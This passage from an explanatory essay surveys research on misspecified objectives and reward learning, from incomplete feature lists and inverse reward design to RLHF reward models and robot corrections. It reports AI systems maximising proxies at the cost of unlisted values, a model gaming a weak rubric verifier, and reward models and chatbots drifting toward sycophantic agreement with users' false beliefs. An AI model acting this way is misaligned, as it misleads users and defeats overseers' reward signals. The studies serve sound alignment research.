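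The beliefs don't have to be true. One of Rakow's cars has a sensor that permanently swaps colours, so it is always wrong about the colour of an oncoming car. Its false beliefs still lead it to turn at the right times.

Sometimes more than one minimal set of features is enough. Suppose that a car has to determine its average acceleration, and that its position readings go wrong in the rain. The car then needs speed and a clock, because position can't reliably replace speed, and adding position to those two is unnecessary. But if the engineers can build in the knowledge that it will not rain, a clock with either speed or position is enough, so whether position is relevant depends on what else the car has. Rakow calls such combinations "weakly relevant" and reserves "relevant" for cases with only one minimal choice.

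This is an achievement because it makes the decision test precise enough for a computer to apply. But the engineers make most of the decisions about what matters before the computer applies it. If the goals leave out the fright of people on the crossing, the method will count any sensor that could detect that fright as unnecessary. The world model matters as much as the goals. IIHS found that two cars did not slow down for a dummy in reflective strips. If the engineers' model assumes that the sensors detect every pedestrian, no calculation within the model will show that clothing can hide one. Rakow accepts that no world model will match reality, and leaves robustness against the unknown to later design steps and future work.

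### What happens to the features left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when a list with most of the right features falls far short of getting most of the right results.

In the model, people care about $L$ features of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. A person gives a robot a score that depends on only $J$ of the features, where $J$ is smaller than $L$, and the robot maximizes that score.

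Their first result is that if the robot settles anywhere, every unlisted feature ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot has settled while some unlisted feature is still above its floor. It could then raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and spending the freed resources on a listed one, so it can't have settled. The robot only has to treat the unlisted feature as a source of spare resources for this to happen, and need not be hostile to it.

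How much harm this does depends on what people lose when a feature runs short. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers list only revenue and engagement. If the other two can't fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each listed feature and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is a substantial loss but not a disaster.

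The loss can be far worse when each unit of a good matters more as the good gets scarcer. Suppose three goods share a budget of 12, so that $a + b + c \le 12$, and their true value is $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$. The designers leave out $c$, which can't fall below 0.01, and tell the system to maximise $\ln a + \ln b$.

| Split $(a, b, c)$ | Score, $\ln a + \ln b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
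| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| about (6, 6, 0.01) | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| about (6, 6, 0.0001), with a lower floor | 3.58 | −5.63 |

When a system starts at (2, 2, 8) and moves resources from $c$ to the other two goods, the score and the true value both rise until the split is even. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, and once $c$ drops below about 1.07, people are worse off than at the start. In the last row, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score by less than 0.002 and lowers the true value by 4.6. As $c$ approaches zero, $\ln c$ falls without limit, and so does the true value.

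Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general condition for this. Name any level of value, however low. If the floor of an unlisted feature is low enough, maximising the incomplete score will eventually take the true value down to that level or below it. This holds for every incomplete list if and only if the states that are both affordable and worth at least a given amount always form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (The three goods meet the condition if one measures each by its logarithm, so that the floor can go down forever.)

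The theorem requires that the goods can't fully replace each other, as gold can't replace food. If the true value were $a + b + c$, the split (6, 6, 0) would be worth 12, the same as (4, 4, 4), and leaving out $c$ would lose no value.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, which it might not be. With a floor of 2 for $c$, the system would stop at (5, 5, 2), which is worth 3.91. That is worse than an even split but better than the starting point of (2, 2, 8), so here the incomplete list did some good. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true value that has a lowest possible level, and surely a bad list can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

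Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some unlisted feature is above its floor today and every achievable state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today. When it holds, maximising the listed features will eventually leave people worse off than if nobody had switched the system on. With the floor of 2, the condition correctly holds for a system that starts at (4, 4, 4) and correctly fails for one that starts at (2, 2, 8).

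This seems the better condition, and it is also easier to use. For each feature missing from a list, an auditor can ask whether losing it completely would make matters worse than they are now, however well everything else went. The auditor still has to think of the missing features. Neither theorem establishes how soon the harm arrives, because both describe only where the maximising ends up.

### Two remedies and what they require

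One of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to have the robot take the full state of the world into account and keep every unlisted feature constant. Starting from (1, 3, 8), the robot could then move only to (2, 2, 8), and any gain in its score would be a gain in true value. But it could never use the surplus of $c$. It would also have to avoid disturbing a large and mostly unknown set of things, which they admit is hard.

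The other is to update the objective over time. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new score, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This isn't safe by itself, because a wasteful robot could destroy a lot of $c$ for a little $a$ before anyone looked. The best policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

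The person should then list the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra value from a little more of a feature, relative to the resources it uses. In the example, a good's sensitivity is 1 divided by its amount, so at (2, 2, 8) the person lists $a$ and $b$. Value rises until the split is even, and the process should stop there.

Combining the remedies works best. The person lists the most and the least sensitive features, and the robot holds the rest fixed. It would go from (2, 2, 8) to (5, 2, 5), then to (5, 3.5, 3.5), and so on towards (4, 4, 4). The true value rises from 3.47 to 3.91 to 4.11 and approaches the maximum of 4.16.

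Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and to know how much each one matters at every point. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is strong, but how strong depends on why a feature was left out. The remedies suit a designer who knows that $c$ matters but omits it because the system can handle only two features at once. They don't help a designer who, like Midas, has never thought of $c$.

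Neth's own suggestion is that people let the system maximise the best score they can devise, stop it when things get worse, and then try a better score. This requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether true value is going up or down. Even that can be difficult to judge, since harm may appear late or be caused by something other than the system. The method also requires that the system let people switch it off.

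### Treating the list as evidence

The remedies so far take the designer's list literally and change it or limit what the robot may do with it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should instead treat the list as evidence of what the designer wants. (Russell is one of the colleagues, and the idea fits his principle that a machine should be uncertain about human preferences.)

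In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She expects grass and dirt paths, and gives weights to those. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never said was bad because she never imagined there would be any.

The robot reasons backwards from what Alice wrote. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

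$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, E[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)]\right)$

where $\xi$ is the path that a robot would take in $\tilde{M}$ if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at this job. In words, she is likely to write a given set of weights to the extent that they produce behaviour she would really like in the environment she was thinking of. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

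Alice's environment had grass in it, so her weights carry information about grass. If she had wanted the robot to seek out grass, these weights would have worked badly. But there was no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same whether its weights penalized lava or rewarded it. The robot can therefore infer that her list contains no information about lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava still has to choose a path. Suppose the true weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one patch of lava scores 2 points more than the detour before lava is counted. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the shortcut, just as a literal-minded robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious by having it choose the path that does best under the worst plausible weights. With a weight of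 −10, the shortcut scores 8 points less than the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

They tested this on small grid maps on which 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided it. In a harder test, the robot had no such feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When the designer's reward used those measurements directly, the method worked about as well. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labeled lava as one of those three, sometimes as the target. With any such list, a robot can be cautious about something new only if the designer's categories preserve some sign that it is new.

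Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would drive around a pot of gold. The robot must also be able to express the true reward, at least roughly, as weights on its features. If it saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights on the three colours would capture what Alice wants. And the robot has to know which situations she had in mind. Midas, for example, might have been thinking of twigs, stones and statues when he made his wish, but not of food.

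### A complete list with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that even if designers think of every relevant feature, that isn't enough. They consider a system whose objective favors more of every feature that people want more of, and which may be wrong only in how it trades one feature against another.

Their example is an AI restaurant manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate figures for each. Better ingredients make customers happier but reduce the number of meals it can serve. Depending on how the system weighs the two, it may end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction at all, even though satisfaction was on its list throughout.

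The theorem behind this concerns efficient states, those in which no feature can rise unless another falls. When the achievable states are bounded, some system with a complete list will lower human value to a level $\eta$ or below if and only if some efficient state is worth $\eta$ or less to people. In the example with three goods, if each has a floor of 0.01, the worst efficient split is (11.98, 0.01, 0.01), worth −6.73, far below the −1.02 that came from leaving out $c$ altogether. An ordinary score can also do damage. If the designers include $c$ but give it a weight of 1/600, with weights of 1 for the other two, the system sets $c$ to about 0.01, the same result as leaving it out.

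A complete list of relevant features guarantees that the system ends up in an efficient state, so it will at least not waste everything. But designers still have to weight the features correctly, and many now try to learn the weights from people's comparisons.

Cross and colleagues also ask how closely a system's values must match people's without assuming a list of features. They describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. It is right about 75% of the settings, but it will crash the trains because it values that setting most.

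If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong value among any number of states can be enough to make a system choose a disastrous one. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a system could agree with people on the value of more than 99.9999% of them and still choose the one that causes a crash. If the states form a continuum, no standard of accuracy short of perfection excludes every such system, because the range in which a system overvalues a disastrous state can always be too narrow for the test to detect.

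These results show that some disastrous systems would pass the tests, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say so, and call the spike construction "not particularly natural". Their model doesn't include which errors training tends to produce, so it can't show how likely such systems are.

They conclude that designers should limit how hard a system maximises. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one. At the junction with 20 switches, a quantilizer that chose evenly among the top 1% would pick the crash about once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser would pick it every time. But the quantilizer will usually miss the best setting even when its values are correct.

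### How an omission shows itself

An omission from the list doesn't show up in the score. In the example with three goods, the score was highest when the true value had collapsed. People discover the omission when someone judges the results without using the list.

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to list the relevant features in advance. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. One way its score could rise without its answers getting better was if the verifier gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

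The other reason is that the rubric might leave something out, and a better verifier didn't fix that. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who graded without it preferred the model before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant to the question. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so they rewarded answers for including things and had no separate penalty for padding or false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues think this explains the decline, though their evidence is correlational. Criteria that reward the presence of some content were associated with longer answers, more claims and lower overall quality.

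Others have tried to fix the scoring. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes criteria during training so that the model can't adapt too closely to what the verifier tends to reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces a plain weighted sum with groups of criteria, or dimensions, that must hold jointly. Either change may make better use of the listed criteria, but neither can add criteria that were left off the list.

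Designers write the list, but what they include depends partly on what can be measured, which is how advertising revenue gets onto a list ahead of a community's well-being. Other people can object if they can see the list and understand it. The car's two numbers are easy to check, but Mahmoud and colleagues' training data contained 32,325 questions, each with its own rubric, and it is hard to imagine an inspector reading them all.

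Neth compares the features to parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. A proxy is like a deal that suits the parties present, and the unlisted features belong to those who are absent. When a manufacturer writes the list for a car, its passengers are customers and can complain about a rough ride. The manufacturer may first learn from a newspaper that the car frightened people on a crossing, because they aren't its customers.

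## Learning what is relevant from people's choices

Designers can have a program estimate the weights from *preference comparisons*, which are people's choices between two options, such as two drives through the same crossing. Chatbot developers don't set the weights by hand, and they don't list the features either.

### From choices to weights

Most such programs rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

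$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot (\varphi(A) - \varphi(B)))}$

Here $\varphi(A)$ is the list of A's features and $w$ is the list of weights. The program subtracts B's features from A's, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 points higher, 88%. The formula allows for mistakes and gives them a higher probability when the rewards are close.

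The program learns the weights by finding the values that make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose gentleness is the only feature, and people see 100 pairs in which A is gentler by one unit. If they pick A 80 times, the best weight is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, because the formula then gives A an 80% chance of being picked. With several features, the program adjusts all the weights together.

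A feature that is the same in both options cancels out of the formula. If no drive in the set frightens anyone on the crossing, the answers contain no information about how much fright matters. The problem is worse if some drives do frighten pedestrians but the people comparing the drives sit in the car and can't see the pedestrians' faces. Fright will then make no difference to their choices, and the program will give it a weight of about zero.

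### Learning the features as well

Adjusting the weights on features can't make up for a poor list of features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note that an earlier study learned nearly the same reward function for every driver. They suspected that its features were too crude to express how drivers differ. They started with four hand-written features (staying in lane, keeping up speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth, a small neural network that learned from the same comparisons what else to measure.

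Fifteen drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives and then 75 more as a test. The fifth feature improved the predictions for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four features already predicted best.

The network learned something about each driver's taste that no designer had named, which is the main reply to doubts that relevance can come from data. But Katz and colleagues chose the network's inputs, which were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. They left out its position along the road because they judged it irrelevant on its own. The network could find new combinations of those four measurements, but it could not have learned that a driver dislikes passing close to cyclists.

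Chatbot developers don't use hand-written features. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request. A neural network, the *reward model*, takes the request and one answer and produces a single number, $r$. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, using $r(A) - r(B)$ in place of the weighted sum, so that the answers people chose get higher numbers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that get high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The reward model learns its own features during training, but they exist only as patterns among its internal numbers, which people can't read directly.

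Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person steers the arm round a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that she may want to keep liquid away from the laptop, but the robot could equally conclude that she wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. A flexible network can represent all of these explanations and many stranger ones, so it needs a lot of varied data to tell them apart. A short list of features would exclude most of the wrong explanations, but it might exclude the right one too.

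### Features that always move together

Even with only two features, a program may be unable to tell from the data which one matters, for example when every gentle drive is also slow. If the two drives in each pair differ by the same amount $d$ in gentleness and in slowness, the weighted sum of these differences is $w_1 d + w_2 d = (w_1 + w_2)d$. People's choices then depend on the weights only through their sum, so the program can learn the sum but not the individual weights.

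Now the car has to choose between drive A, which is gentle and fast, and drive B, which is rough and slow. The differences in gentleness and slowness are $(+1, -1)$.

| Weights on gentleness and slowness | Predicted share picking A when A is gentler and slower by 1 | Predicted share picking A on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

All three rows fit the old choices equally well but give completely different predictions for the new one. Many programs choose small weights when several sets fit the data equally well, so they would choose (1, 1) here. That rule is part of the program and has nothing to do with the passenger.

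Another million comparisons of the old kind would not help. A single answer about the new pair would. If the person picks A, the odds of (2, 0) against (0, 2) rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. What a program can learn therefore depends on which pairs people see. (A system can look for underspecified features of this kind and ask about them, so long as it can represent them at all.)

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the same point about chatbots in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Many reward functions explain the same comparisons, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. They call a feature spurious if it adds no information about how good an answer is once the answer's other features are known. This definition is relative to a set of answers, so a feature can be spurious in one set and relevant in another.

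Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, they assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden factors generate the text of the answers, and prove that a program can then recover the non-spurious ones from the data. But the choices don't distinguish between the rows of the table above, so any method that picks the right row must rely on its assumptions to do so. It is hard to check whether real comparisons satisfy those assumptions.

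### Which features the comparisons reward

Researchers used to test for one suspected feature at a time, usually length. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find the features in seven public datasets. For each dataset, they turned the difference between two answers into numbers and trained a network to describe each difference with about 4 out of 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. On average, these few readable features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

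The datasets come from very different people. Visitors to the website LMArena compare anonymous chatbots on any topic they like, and Reddit users vote on one another's replies. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment held conversations about values, while those for HH-RLHF judged how helpful and harmless an assistant was.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
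|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainability | −34 |

The last row almost certainly doesn't reflect people's politics, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were marking down answers for going off topic. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that sustainability itself is bad, even though the annotators judged relevance correctly in each case.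 It could then mark down an answer about sustainability when someone has asked how to insulate a house, where the topic is relevant.

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, where a reward model's errors can be proved. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used such questions to test five openly available reward models, four of them close to the best of their kind. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now scored the user's wrong answer highest on between 24% and 63% of the questions. The models also penalised honest doubt, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

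To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer that was either about as short or padded to 477 words. The oldest model gave padded answers higher scores, as earlier research would predict. The developers of several newer models had chosen the training data to remove that preference. More surprisingly, those models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

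*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several even cruder features that a program can count, including paragraph breaks, words copied from the question and exclamation marks.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Agreement with the user, called *sycophancy*, has attracted the most attention because it seems to get worse during the training that should make chatbots better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if annotators tend to choose answers that go along with a user's false belief over answers that correct it, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and training then makes the chatbot agree more.

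The reward depends on how strongly people prefer an answer as well as how often. Suppose annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but the tenth correction is so good that they pick it 99% of the time. They favour agreement in most pairs. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the average log-odds for agreement is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$. The reward therefore slightly favours correction.

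When the reward does favour agreement, a small advantage can have a large effect. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot ends up giving each answer with a probability proportional to

$\pi_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times \exp(r/\beta)$

where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ is how likely the answer was before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose a chatbot goes along with a false belief 20% of the time, agreeing answers all score half a point more than corrections, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The odds of agreement are multiplied by $e^2$, and the chatbot now agrees 65% of the time.

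Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They also had a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. When it had more answers to choose from, the chatbot agreed more often on questions where the reward model had learned to favour agreement, and corrected the user more often on the rest.

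### Removing a spurious feature

Researchers can try to remove a reward model's preference for something irrelevant once they know about it. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed the component in that direction from every answer's list. This reduced the penalty for hedging. The same method reduced the faults related to length and, in most of the models, to an answer's position in a list, with little loss of general accuracy.

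It didn't work for agreement. Whatever reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. This makes sense, because agreement is spurious only when the user is wrong, and a reward model can't tell whether she is wrong without the correct answer.

Lamparth and colleagues found a different problem, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small chatbot and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open questions of fact but not on multiple-choice questions, where results did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. With the penalty, training had apparently reinforced another feature that raised the chatbot's score.

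The usual tests would miss this because they check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of existing answers, whereas the model will be used to train a chatbot that writes new kinds of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the fault elsewhere, even if the testers know exactly how good every answer in the set is. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked. They sensibly recommend training chatbots with the repaired reward and tracking several features of what those chatbots write, though this will reveal faults only in the features that testers thought to track.

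Some methods start from the relevant features instead of the spurious ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ in one real quality at a time, and other pairs that differ only on the surface and count as ties. This raised average accuracy on a standard test, RewardBench, by up to 5.4%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the reward model keep two separate representations, one for what causes an answer to be good and one for everything else, and reports scores that depend much less on length. Both are improvements, but the first method still needs a list of real qualities, now written by a language model, even though learning was supposed to replace such lists.

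### What people leave out of the picture

The problem so far has been that people's choices reflect several things at once. Their choices can also fail to reflect something they care about a great deal.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation, which they call a *construal*, and that they choose the picture sensibly. The value of a picture $c$ is

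$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan based on that picture turns out in the real world, and $C(c)$ is the number of things in the picture.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driver overtaking a car while another is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Suppose she gains 10 points for overtaking safely, loses 100 for a crash, and loses 1 for each car she keeps in mind. If she thinks only of the car in front, she pulls out into the one in the passing lane and scores −101. If she keeps both moving cars in mind, she scores 8. With all three she scores 7, because the parked car takes attention but doesn't change what she should do. Applying the decision test with a penalty for attention therefore means keeping only the two moving cars in mind.

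Ho and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. In their first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. To test whether people had merely noticed whatever lay near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that mattered a lot to the plan but lay far from the best path. People remembered those better too. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good picture without first considering all the others, a question very close to the frame problem.

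Programs that learn from behaviour usually assume that a person knew all the facts when planning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realising it is one. A program that assumes she knows could infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

In their longer example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice treats all buildings as obstacles. Suppose a program watches three walks. On two of them, the bakery lies behind such a building and she goes to the fast-food place. On the third, the way is clear and she goes to the bakery. Suppose also that, 90% of the time, people go to their favourite of the places they think they can reach.

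A program that assumes Alice knows about the doors sees two votes for fast food and one for the bakery. If it began with no opinion, it is now 90% sure that she prefers fast food. A second program considers both what she wants, $R$, and how she pictures the town, $\tilde{T}$. It uses Bayes' rule on the two together:

$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \text{walks}) \propto P(\text{walks} \mid R, \tilde{T}) \, P(R, \tilde{T})$

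If the program started with a 50% probability that she knew about the doors, it now assigns an 83% probability to her preferring the bakery. The other program inferred the opposite preference from the same walks.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where the first kind of program drew wrong conclusions with high confidence. When they showed the routes to 100 people and asked what the walker knew and wanted, people's judgments were much closer to the second program's. To learn what others value, an observer evidently has to guess what they have noticed.

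That guess makes the earlier difficulty worse, because not noticing something and not caring about it can lead to the same choice. Without the third walk, the second program would estimate only a 36% chance that Alice prefers the bakery. Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer what 1,000 simulated drivers tended to ignore by looking at how they drove. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones quite well. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the drivers mostly kept parked cars in mind anyway. Nobody has yet shown that this works for real drivers.

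Presumably people who compare chatbots' answers also simplify. Someone comparing two long answers about a medicine may look at the layout and tone and never check the dose. Her choice will then suggest that the dose hardly matters to her, though she would care about it most if she knew it was wrong.

### Who decides when the data seem to

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was an early and influential use of RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes its developers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The developers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this the extension model, because the annotators extend the developers'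 judgment to more cases than the developers could handle themselves. This is a reasonable way to get consistent data, but it makes agreement among the remaining annotators poor evidence of what people in general want.

Whoever produces the answers has at least as much influence as whoever writes the instructions. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, for example, no annotator can express a preference for traditional ones. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 chatbots, and Movva and colleagues found that these answers differed mainly in style and in whether the chatbot engaged with the subject. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differed in substance, such as whether they mentioned social justice.

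Even the way people give their answers matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the interface and to people's training altered the preferences they expressed, although the reward they were judging by stayed the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers are not preferences at all, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data looks like routine cleaning, and there may be good reasons to do it, but it flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

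Combining people's choices into one set of scores can make lasting disagreement between people look like inconsistency within each person. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Suppose each person always picks the format she likes. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to everyone at once, gives lists an advantage of $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5 points. It would give the same result if every person picked paragraphs 18% of the time. A chatbot trained hard on that result will write lists for everyone, including the people who always choose paragraphs.

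More is at stake when the subject is moral. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people what respectful behaviour meant in a simple game about picking apples in neighbouring orchards, and nine others how a self-driving car should make ethical decisions. The participants' definitions varied widely. Blair and colleagues warn that pooling them would amount to a collective decision and might lose the minority's view.

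Companies also decide how much weight to give people's choices relative to other considerations. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one of several changes had been a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days later and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

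Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, which also involves choosing whose preferences to give more weight. A flippant joke makes an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. The proportions of the mixture therefore help determine how much a chatbot jokes, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The dislike of refusals on LMArena is the clearest case. The program found it without anyone having to suspect it in advance, and in that respect learning did better than a designer's list. Movva and colleagues looked at the strongest examples and found that the refusals were mostly proper responses to toxic requests, but visitors had voted for the answer that complied. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes in which the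 feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%, and the model did as well as before on everything else. Most people would probably approve of the change, but the visitors who cast those votes had no say in it.

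## Finding and filling gaps in what people taught

Researchers discovered the votes against refusals on LMArena by going through the data afterwards. A robot in someone's kitchen has no research team to do that. If its training left out something its user cares about, the robot has to detect the gap itself, or the user will have to keep correcting it.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

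Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and the only feature in its reward function is the arm's height above the table. The cup is tilting, so the user twists the arm upright, which also changes its height a little. A standard learning program treats every push as evidence about the features it has, so it infers that the user wants the arm at a different height. The arm starts to move up and down, and the cup still tilts.

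Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, attribute this to the program picking whichever of its possible reward functions best fits the push without checking whether that one fits well.

They add that step by measuring how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down. If she twisted it hard and it sank only slightly, there was a much easier way to lower it, so she was probably trying to do something else. The robot's confidence that its features explain the push is

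$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$

where $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of directions in which she can push, and $\lambda$ is how much the model assumes she dislikes effort. If $k/2\lambda$ is 1, a push of 5 units where 4.9 would have been enough gives a confidence of about 1. Where 1 unit would have been enough, the confidence is about 0.04. The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes its weights.

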